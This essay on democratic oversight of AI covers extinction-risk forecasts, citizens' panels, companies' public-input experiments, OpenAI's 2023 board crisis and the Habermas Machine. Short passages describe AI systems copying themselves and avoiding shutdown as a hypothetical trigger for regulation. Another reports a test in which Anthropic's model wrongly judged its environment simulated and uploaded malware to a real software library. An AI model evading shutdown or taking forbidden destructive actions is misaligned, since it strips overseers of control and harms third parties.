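Replacing voters with experts, as an epistocracy would, would not give a government one reliable estimate of the danger. A council of the tournament's superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at 0.38%, and a council of its AI specialists would put it at 3%, so whoever appointed the council would largely determine the estimate. Specialists who read the same authors and attend the same meetings may also share errors that a majority vote among them would not remove.

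More knowledge might not settle the matter either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with ideas from safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning those ideas may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to learn them. The sceptics studied the subject for 80 hours and barely changed their views, which is evidence that unfamiliarity does not fully explain low concern.

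AI systems that make forecasts may not end the dispute either. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But nobody has yet shown that they are as good at predicting what would happen if a government adopted a particular policy, and their forecasts for 2100 are as hard to check as a person's.

The experiments also give reason to doubt that a citizens' assembly would reach agreement on the risk of extinction. If people with this much skill and time could not agree, a randomly chosen panel that did might just have followed its most persuasive speaker. The adversarial collaboration achieved something closer to List's "meta-agreement". The participants learned that they disagreed less about whether powerful AI would come than about how quickly it would take over and how hard it would be to kill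 everyone.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on a probability. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. A 0.38% chance of losing eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, so even the lower estimate would justify a large safety effort.

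A permanent ban is harder to agree on because AI's benefits matter too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if AI progress was rapid and 85 if it was slow. The same panel thought rapid progress would add eight percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Forecasters have no special authority to say whether ten more years of life are worth that added risk.

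A legislature could still use their cruxes. It could pass a law now to halt the training of more powerful systems if independent testers found that a model could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who think such a finding very unlikely should expect the law to do almost no harm, and people who fear extinction would have a safeguard in place before they needed it.

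## Citizens' panels on AI in the United States, Switzerland and Taiwan

A citizens' panel can show what ordinary people want from AI once they have heard the case for and against it, but it is unlikely to settle the dispute about whether AI could cause human extinction. Polls give only a broad indication of how the public would judge a particular rule, as Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026). Since 2023, companies, universities and governments have convened panels on AI on five continents.

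### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the deliberative poll in the 1980s to estimate what the whole public would think if it had time to study an issue. A forum on AI glasses that Meta and the lab held in November 2025 shows how such a poll works.

The organisers recruited 319 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, sex and education, along with a control group that answered the same surveys but did not take part in the event. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10, then received briefing materials, checked by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against the proposals. Just over half also asked questions of a chatbot that could draw only on those materials.

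The participants talked by video in small groups. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members and intervened if somebody was rude. Each group wrote questions for experts with competing views, who answered them in front of everyone. Afterwards the participants took the survey again, and nobody asked them to agree on a verdict. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published these results, among others:

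| Proposal | Support before and after | Opposition before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The user should control when AI glasses process their surroundings and record | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% |
| The glasses should always be processing and decide by themselves when to record | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% |
| Workplaces and schools should set their own rules for the glasses | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% |
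| Governments should decide how people use the glasses in public | 31.6% → 38.9% | 48.8% → 46.4% |
| Nobody should set rules for using the glasses in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% |

Some of this movement came from people who had no opinion at first. About one in ten gave no answer on most proposals before the event, and very few did so afterwards. For example, support for government control rose by 7 points, but its average rating rose only from 4.05 to 4.25. The fall in support for having no rules is clearer evidence that people changed their minds.

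The lab compared participants with the control group only on the first survey, when the two groups held similar views on all but two proposals. It did not publish how the control group's views changed, so some of the participants' shifts might have happened without deliberation, perhaps because the first survey made people think about AI glasses.

### Other American forums

Stanford also held a national deliberation on AI policy in October 2025. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that help make decisions about people in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law does not cover generative AI.

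Stanford compared the participants with control groups, but all these groups were small. On a question that splits people evenly, a simple comparison of final answers could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado.

The following month, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in this Industry-Wide Forum. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get the user's approval before finishing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about a user's culture rather than guess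 it from location or language. Both summaries give these findings without figures or a control-group comparison, so they don't show how much deliberation changed participants' views.

Meta's first forum on AI, in 2023, was much larger. In it, 1,545 people in four countries discussed chatbots (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). The questions included whether a chatbot should give edgy answers, which sources it should cite and whether it should use past conversations.

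### A citizens' assembly in Switzerland

The EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva organised a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose the members. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and 734 people filled in a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to give up four days. The organisers then drew 40 members by lottery, weighting each volunteer's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

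The weighting mattered because the volunteers were not typical. About 49% had a university-level education, compared with 44% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The share in the final group was 37.5%. But no weighting could correct for interest in the subject, since only one in forty of the people invited had volunteered.

The members met over two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center and questioned two members of parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups of issues. They cut these to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed.

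The members made 20 proposals, by the organisers' count. They wanted a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI's users and providers, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They also proposed a label for works made by humans and a right for authors to refuse to let AI use their work. These proposals are specific enough for a parliament to consider. Others, such as a call to "encourage and rethink career transitions", leave nearly all the details to whoever carries them out.

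No authority had promised to act on the assembly's proposals. The organisers offer them as a basis for political and academic discussion, so the assembly reached at most level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

One proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL, the assembly's host, as a possible recipient. The members rated the EPFL team's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but missing arguments or experts are hard to notice. But the hosts may have had little influence on the proposal. Universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey, with 57% of respondents trusting them to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies.

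### An afternoon online in Taiwan

Taiwan held the best-known citizens' panel connected to a law on AI. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs commissioned the online event, which took place on 23 March 2024. The ministry called it a citizens' deliberative assembly but ran it as a deliberative poll. According to the ministry's *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, the organisers texted 200,000 random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. They chose participants by sex, age and region, and 447 attended, in 44 groups of about ten. The participants watched two short videos, discussed a list of proposals and questioned eight experts in one afternoon, compared with the Cambridge board's hundred hours.

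The participants were more educated than the wider population, although Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, has described the two groups as statistically the same. About 88% of participants had been to college, because the organisers did not match the sample on education. About 93% said they needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with the organisers' target of 54%.

Support for most of the proposals fell after the discussion. It fell from 83% to 56% for requiring large platforms to disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content, from 90% to 86% for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI, and from 90% to 84% for suspending AI systems that break the standards. The ministry mentions no control group.

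Large majorities still backed nearly everything on the list, so participants had not turned against regulation. They may have noticed drawbacks they had overlooked. For example, disclosing an algorithm can help scammers evade it. The result is a reason to be wary of polls in which one answer sounds obviously good. An ordinary survey would have shown 83% support for disclosure, but that support fell by a third after an afternoon of discussion.

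### What became law

Taiwan's Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force in the summer of 2024, about four months after the event. The table compares some of the participants' views with the law's main duties for online advertising platforms, as Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* describes them.

| What participants supported (share afterwards) | What the Act provides |
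|---|---|
| Labels or watermarks on AI-generated content (90%) | A notice on advertisements that show a person's likeness made with AI |
| Suspending users who seriously break information standards (87%) | Temporary suspension of accounts behind suspected scam advertisements |
| Heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI (86%) | Fines of about $7,000 to $345,000 for breaking anti-fraud duties |
| Suspending AI systems that break the standards (84%) | No such power over AI systems, but the government can restrict access to a platform after serious violations |
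| A representative citizens' group to oversee fact-checking (79%) | No equivalent |
| Disclosure of platforms' algorithms (56%) | Yearly reports on removed advertisements and suspended accounts |

Several of the law's strongest provisions are not among the proposals in the ministry's results. Platforms must verify who places and pays for each advertisement, and they must remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of learning about it. A platform that fails to act may have to compensate the victims jointly with the scammer.

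Accounts of the event also differ about its purpose. Tang says the government convened it in response to fraudulent deepfake advertisements, and that an idea advanced only if it convinced the other nine people at the table. The four questions in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* are broader, covering how platforms should deal with false information and whether they or the government should take the lead. Some ideas for the law may have come from the text messages or the tables, but the ministry says only that the public's views align with a bill the cabinet had recently drafted. The assembly probably gave that bill useful support, but there is little evidence that its participants wrote the bill.

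In May 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about $34,000) under the law for two Facebook advertisements that did not name the advertiser or the funder. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Threads would become the seventh platform covered by the law that September. In December 2025 the legislature increased the penalties for fraud, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislative Yuan passes law amendments to increase fraud penalties* (2025).

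Taiwan's four months was fast compared with the 22 that France took to turn its climate convention's proposals into law. But Taiwan's cabinet already had a bill, and hardly anyone defends scams. A panel on whether to slow down AI would have neither advantage.

### Whether discussion makes groups extreme

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long warned that discussion can make a group's judgment worse. People in a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they gain confidence when others agree. Those who want approval also move a little further in the group's direction. In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado by having people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships in separate groups. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado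 Springs groups more conservative, and disagreement within the groups shrank.

Deliberative polls have several features meant to prevent group polarization. Organisers assign people to groups at random, so most groups contain a mix of views. The briefing presents both sides, a moderator stops anyone from dominating, and participants record their final opinions in a survey instead of agreeing on a common position. These features seem to work. Robert Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues studied 21 deliberative polls and found no regular or strong tendency for groups to become more extreme.

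*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found a similar result in four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Three came from America in One Room, a series on divisive national issues, and the fourth was Meta's forum on chatbots. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. Opinions overall also became slightly less spread out.

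That is a modest change, and publicity for these events can make it sound larger. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* reports on 175 voters who met for a weekend. Support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 9% to 30% among Republicans and from 41% to 69% among Democrats, so the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 39.

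Random assignment also cannot balance a group if most of the country shares one view. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, so most members of a typical American group would start with that view. In Taiwan, 12 of the 44 groups consisted entirely of people from digital occupations, which is closer to the situation Sunstein described. The Swiss members had to agree on a text and voted on it together, so they had more reason than poll participants to go along with the majority.

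### Better judgment or the influence of the briefing

Nearly every panel has made its participants think better of AI. In Meta's forums, the share of participants who said AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten national samples, by between 1 and 12 points. In Taiwan it rose by 9 to 15 points, depending on the area of life. The Swiss members also ended with a more favourable view. In a deliberative poll with a control group, described on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, Arnesen and colleagues also found that participants became more supportive of AI in public services after learning about particular uses.

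Group polarization cannot explain this pattern. It might account for the rise in Nigeria from 77% positive to 89%. But in the American forum on AI glasses, only 38% were positive at the start, so polarization should have lowered that share, and instead it rose to 47%. The information or the experience of the event is a more likely cause.

The organisers had a stake in the results. Meta sells AI products, EPFL does AI research, and trust in Taiwan's digital ministry rose by 9 points during an event the ministry had paid for. Yet participants also became more critical of AI on some questions. At Meta's forum, opposition to glasses that start recording by themselves rose by 18 points, even though Meta makes such glasses. In Taiwan, the share who saw negative effects of AI on daily life rose from 16% to 35%.

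The results of knowledge tests are less encouraging, because people learned the vocabulary much better than how the technology works. At Meta's 2025 forum, the share who could identify frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what an AI "hallucination" was rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who could say how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%. In Taiwan, participants correctly answered about half a question more, on average, than before.

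That is enough for some decisions. Anyone who has been filmed without permission can judge whether a stranger's glasses should record automatically. Judging whether a laboratory could control a superintelligent system takes a different kind of knowledge, and these events give no reason to think participants would acquire it in a weekend.

Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans discuss proposals from the four polls with AI chatbots for about ten minutes, instead of studying a briefing and meeting other citizens. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the original polls. The shifts in the polls therefore probably didn't depend on the choices of one set of briefing writers, although this evidence is indirect, and chatbots and Stanford's experts may rely on many of the same sources. Talking to chatbots did not narrow the gap between the parties, which suggests that meeting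 real opponents helps narrow it.

A more direct test would give half the participants a briefing written by people who fear superintelligence and the other half one written by people who don't. If both halves reached similar views after hearing the same experts, organisers could reasonably claim to have improved people's judgment. If the halves stayed far apart, whoever wrote the briefing would have largely decided the result. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must choose what participants read and that nobody can do so neutrally. The problem would be worse for a panel on extinction than for one on glasses, because the experts who might write the briefing disagree so widely.

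### What the panels did not discuss

Most panels have dealt with how people should use AI products or how platforms should behave. None of those described here had to decide whether anyone should build superintelligence, so they provide little direct evidence of how citizens would handle that question.

Claudia Chwalisz is the founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. In the organisation's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she argues that AI companies often leave the key questions out of their own consultations. She also asks whether a process can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it.

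But the Swiss members chose their own issues, and they did not take up the question either. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. In its preamble, the assembly asks for limits on AI's power to make decisions alone and warns that AI is a "good servant, bad master", but none of its proposals specifies systems that nobody should build. The members may have thought that Switzerland could do little about companies in California and China. They also heard more about how AI works, digital sovereignty and regulation than about extinction.

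Participants in several panels preferred human control. Americans wanted to decide when their smart glasses record, Americans and Indians wanted to approve an AI agent's actions, and Swiss participants did not want AI to decide for them. People with these views would probably be cautious about a system that nobody could overrule. The panels do not show how much wealth or medical progress they would give up to avoid such a system, which is the harder part of the decision.

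### Panels and organised politics

Henry Farrell's doubts about disinterested debate extend to minipublics. He and fellow political scientist Hahrie Han think research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to them. A minipublic meets, reports and dissolves, so its members never have to deal with one another again. Farrell and Han argue that democracy depends on lasting groups, such as parties, movements and civic associations, where people form many of their opinions. These groups bargain with their rivals year after year, and the losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win.

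One example is the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors, patients and donors' families fought over it for ten years before reaching a compromise that most could accept. Another is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes churches, Islamic centres, rural organisers and childcare providers. It helped to pass a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate.

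The Swiss assembly has ended, and no organisation exists to campaign for its 40 members' proposals, whereas a ministry backed Taiwan's participants. American opponents of data centres organised, voted and won binding rules in dozens of towns within a year.

Organised politics also has gaps. People organise most easily around harms they already feel, as the data-centre votes showed, and ten years of bargaining would be far too slow for superintelligence. Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition. For instance, a panel could tell a union or a party which limits on AI its supporters would still favour after hearing the drawbacks.

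### Which decisions suit an assembly

In an August 2026 essay, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue thinks assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear. They can also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. In Xiyue's view, they should not diagnose technical incidents, because that work requires speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details might be dangerous.

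If an AI system began copying itself to outside computers, engineers would have to find out how, and officials might have hours to respond. An assembly that had met a year earlier could already have given them guidance, which British ministers lacked when they faced Covid-19 in March 2020. For example, it could have decided that a regulator may close a data centre for up to 30 days if two independent testers agree on the danger, and must then publish its reasons.

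Xiyue's scheme works less well for the decision to build superintelligence, which depends on a technical estimate as much as on values. An assembly could set 1% as the highest chance of human extinction it would accept. The risk would fall within that limit by the superforecasters' median estimate from 2022 but exceed it by the AI specialists' median. The assembly would also have to decide what developers may do while the experts disagree.

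## AI companies that asked the public for rules

An AI company that asks the public for advice can ignore the answer and often has commercial reasons to. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked people how their models should behave. Anthropic went furthest in 2023, when it trained a model on rules that members of the public had written.

### From votes to training rules

Anthropic ran the experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public a say over technology. The experiment used Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles. For each prompt in a database, a second model judges which of two answers fits a principle better, and the main model learns from those judgments which answers to prefer. Before the experiment, Anthropic's staff had chosen the principles.

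*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 Americans supplied an alternative set of rules. A survey company recruited them to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants also needed to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because people without that familiarity had made off-topic suggestions in a trial run. The sample therefore left out everyone who had not followed AI at all, a large part of the country in 2023.

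The participants used Polis, a website where people agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They never discussed anything with one another, so although Anthropic called this online deliberation, it was closer to a survey in which the respondents write the questions.

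The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, duplicate, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To find statements that both groups accepted, the team scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other group that did. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, narrowly missing the cut-off of 0.723. This rule strongly protects minorities. If one group contained four-fifths of the participants and 95% of them agreed with a statement, but only half of the smaller group did, the statement would have 86% support overall but score only 0.475.

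The team took the highest-scoring public statements until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, because it did not know whether the training would work with a much longer list. It then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

This procedure left out the hardest disagreements. One statement was that AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another was that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the public constitution contained no principle for resolving a conflict that any widely used AI system will face. It also did not rank its principles, so the model had to choose between them when they clashed.

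### How the public's model compared

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on the needs of disabled people. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions, and Huang and colleagues compared them:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
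| Knowledge and language (correct answers) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (correct answers) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as people rated it (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as people rated it (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |
| Social bias | Lower in all nine categories | Higher in all nine categories |

A gap of 22 Elo points means that raters preferred the standard model about 53% of the time. Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in harmlessness, while Huang and colleagues found the gap just large enough to be statistically significant.

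Letting the public write the rules did not make the model noticeably less capable, and it slightly reduced bias. It is less clear whether the model followed those rules, because the researchers had no direct test. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake, since some of the public's principles may have had few relevant prompts. There are some signs that the rules had an effect. For example, when asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

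### OpenAI's ten teams and the Model Spec

OpenAI funded outside teams to run experiments through its Democratic Inputs program, which it announced in May 2023. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team produced guidelines for chatbots that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But each of the team's sessions included a few people who strongly opposed any limit on what an assistant may answer, and the majority outvoted them.

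Many teams also found that people's views changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. National polls on whether AI does more harm than good have been much steadier, so people may have firmer opinions about AI in general than about what a chatbot should say. A company that asks only once about chatbot behavior could easily mistake a passing opinion for a settled one.

OpenAI then formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its models. The team's main project so far concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

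That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If it counts pairs of answers, a random ranking would have agreed with people half the time. The ranking model had also learned from human preference data, so it may sometimes have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

Where people and the Spec disagreed, a researcher or an AI model drafted changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) names two public preferences that the company did not adopt: political content tailored to particular audiences, and erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single answers without considering wider effects, such as mass political manipulation or the safety of children. These concerns are sensible, but they are also a reason to tell participants about the drawbacks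 and ask again, as a deliberative poll would.

OpenAI also warned that changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed. The highest rules cover matters such as catastrophic risk and the lowest cover tone and style, so the public had the most influence over the rules with the lowest stakes.

### What followed

Anthropic did not repeat the 2023 exercise before publishing its new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that more than a dozen outsiders, including a California judge and a Vatican official, reviewed the 84-page document. Another reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic admits its constitution does not flow "from the governed".

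Anthropic could have reached far more people. As Landemore points out in her appeal to the heads of AI companies, in 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But it asked them how they used AI and what they hoped for from it, not to write or approve rules. It also left out people who don't use Claude, though Claude's behaviour can affect them too.

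At OpenAI, too, staff still control the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that anyone at the company can propose a change and that a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. It also says that public feedback led to many revisions.

Even if the public wrote the rules, a model might not follow them. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience that he could not promise Claude would always obey its constitution. In one test, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time wrongly concluded that the internet it was using was simulated and uploaded malware to a real software library. This arguably broke one of the constitution's absolute rules. To have real control, the public would therefore need a say in both the constitution and the tests a model must pass before release.

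### How much power the companies gave up

Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels framework grades a process by how much of a decision the company hands over, from nothing at level 0 to control over future processes at level 5.

Ovadya and colleagues count Collective Constitutional AI as a move from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic used one of the public's principles to train a model it released, but the company chose which one. If Anthropic had said beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's statements, the project could have reached level 2. A binding promise to adopt the result could have taken it to level 3.

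The table also includes Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outsiders that reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms. The grades for OpenAI's projects and Claude's constitution are inferences from the framework's definitions.

| Process | What the company did with the result | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Trained a research model on it and used one principle in a released model | 1 |
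| Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Studied the teams' methods and findings | At most 1 |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | Adopted some changes after internal review | 1 |
| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Consulted experts it had chosen | 0 |
| Oversight Board rulings on individual posts | Has to follow them | 4 |
| Oversight Board advice on general policy | May ignore it | 1 |

The Oversight Board's rulings show that a company can give up power over a narrow set of decisions. But the Board's members do not represent the public, so a process can reach a high level without being democratic. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask how representative and well informed a process is, whether the company can bind itself to the result, and whether outsiders trust it. A badly informed panel with binding power could commit the company to a bad decision.

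They think the moral case for handing a decision to the public is strongest when it affects outsiders who cannot reasonably opt out and its effects are large enough to justify the cost. A chatbot's tone hardly meets these conditions, since a user who dislikes it can usually change it, but releasing a system that might escape human control meets all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI have consulted the public about how chatbots should answer, but in these projects neither asked whether to build or release such a system.

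### Market research or a share of power

Critics say these consultations resemble market research. The company chooses the questions, assumes the product will exist and uses the answers that suit it. Meanwhile, it decides on releases and military contracts without asking the public. OpenAI has a business interest in knowing what people will tolerate, since one of the Model Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate".

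The comparison with market research is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic and OpenAI published their data and described the weaknesses of their methods, which firms doing market research seldom do. OpenAI also turned down a request for erotica that would probably have attracted paying customers. But the company made that decision alone too, so the complaint about power still applies.

The companies have reasons to keep control. They know their models better than the public does, and a survey of 1,000 people can miss dangers that appear only when millions use a product. Training is also difficult, and Anthropic doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the method's inventors. These are good reasons not to let a short survey bind a company, but much weaker reasons to avoid level 2, which lets the company keep a veto. A company could publish in advance its grounds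 for refusing a rule, such as illegality or a specific safety risk. It would then lose only the freedom to reject the public's rules on other grounds.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes taking part of the decision away from the companies. A council of 100 randomly selected citizens would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from those proposed by companies, research groups and public petitions. A company would have to train its models on one of the three to win federal contracts. The plan has more force than any of the companies' consultations, though experts from government and industry would write the council's training materials. It also covers only how models behave, so companies would still decide whether to build more powerful ones.

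### OpenAI's board and its employees

Without public input, these decisions fall to small groups inside the companies. On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In principle the board was a strong safeguard, because its duty was to humanity and most of its members held no shares. But it did not explain its accusation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was reinstated and most of the directors had left.

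The board also knew less than it should have. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the case is weak evidence about whether insiders would stop a dangerous model. But it shows that a legal right to decide has little effect if the staff and investors refuse to go along. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A citizens' panel that tried to block a profitable release could meet the same resistance and would probably need a law behind it to succeed.

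Employees may also push for caution. In *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, Merchant (2026) attributes public fears that Anthropic's AI may wipe out humanity to warnings from the company's leaders and its current and former staff.

Warnings from people whose careers depend on AI weaken the claim that such people will avoid thinking about its dangers. But managers could ignore a warning and release the model anyway, unless a large share of the staff threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

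### Companies that write rules for one another

A company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so the leading companies have begun to set rules together. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the result as a national structure for self-government. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release safety tests and incident reports. The companies modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises that body, but the AI companies' version has no such supervisor.

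The government has not been a reliable check either. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development. In late September 2026, the companies' leaders signed a voluntary accord with the White House that lets them meet to agree on safety standards. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission revealed that it was investigating several of the companies. Austin argues that the administration can now approve the cooperation it likes and use competition law against any that slows AI down. If so, companies that wanted a pause might be unable to agree on one.

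Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. According to Merchant, who calls it self-serving, it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Requiring the risk to be imminent is a particular problem, because specialists disagree so widely about the largest dangers that a regulator might struggle to prove one was close. Still, the bill would let officials stop a release, a power that none of the companies' consultations gave the public, and Congress could lower the thresholds without Anthropic's consent.

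## AI as mediator and as persuader in public debate

AI companies have asked the public how chatbots should behave, but chatbots can also change how the public reasons. The same kind of model can help people with opposing views find a statement they all accept, or persuade them individually to adopt a particular view. Researchers have tested both uses. Three of the more encouraging experiments involved Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google, which has a commercial interest in AI.

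### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind presented in October 2024. It takes its name from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. A round lasts about 15 minutes and deals with one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

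1. Each member privately writes a short opinion with reasons, about 65 words on average.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, judging from what that member wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in a ranked-choice election, and shows the group the drafts that do best.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
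6. The system drafts new statements in light of the critiques. The members rank those too, then choose between the old winner and the new one.

The counting rule in step 4 prevents similar statements from splitting the vote for a popular view. Suppose three of five members would accept licences for the most powerful AI systems and two want a ban, and the model drafts two nearly identical statements for licences and one for a ban. If each member had a single vote, the three who accept licences might split two to one between their drafts, and the ban would tie for first place with two votes. If members rank all three statements, either licensing draft beats the ban by three votes to two.

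### The machine against human mediators

In 75 groups, the researchers picked one member at random to act as mediator, trained them to write group statements and offered a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. This margin is modest, and the human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to 105, but members still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

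Members of each group also moved closer to agreement. The margin between the two sides of a question grew by about 8 percentage points on average, as when a 60–40 split becomes 64–36. When people only read one another's opinions, the margin did not change. But groups seem to have converged just as much when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having any mediator. The machine's advantage would then be speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and a person takes several minutes.

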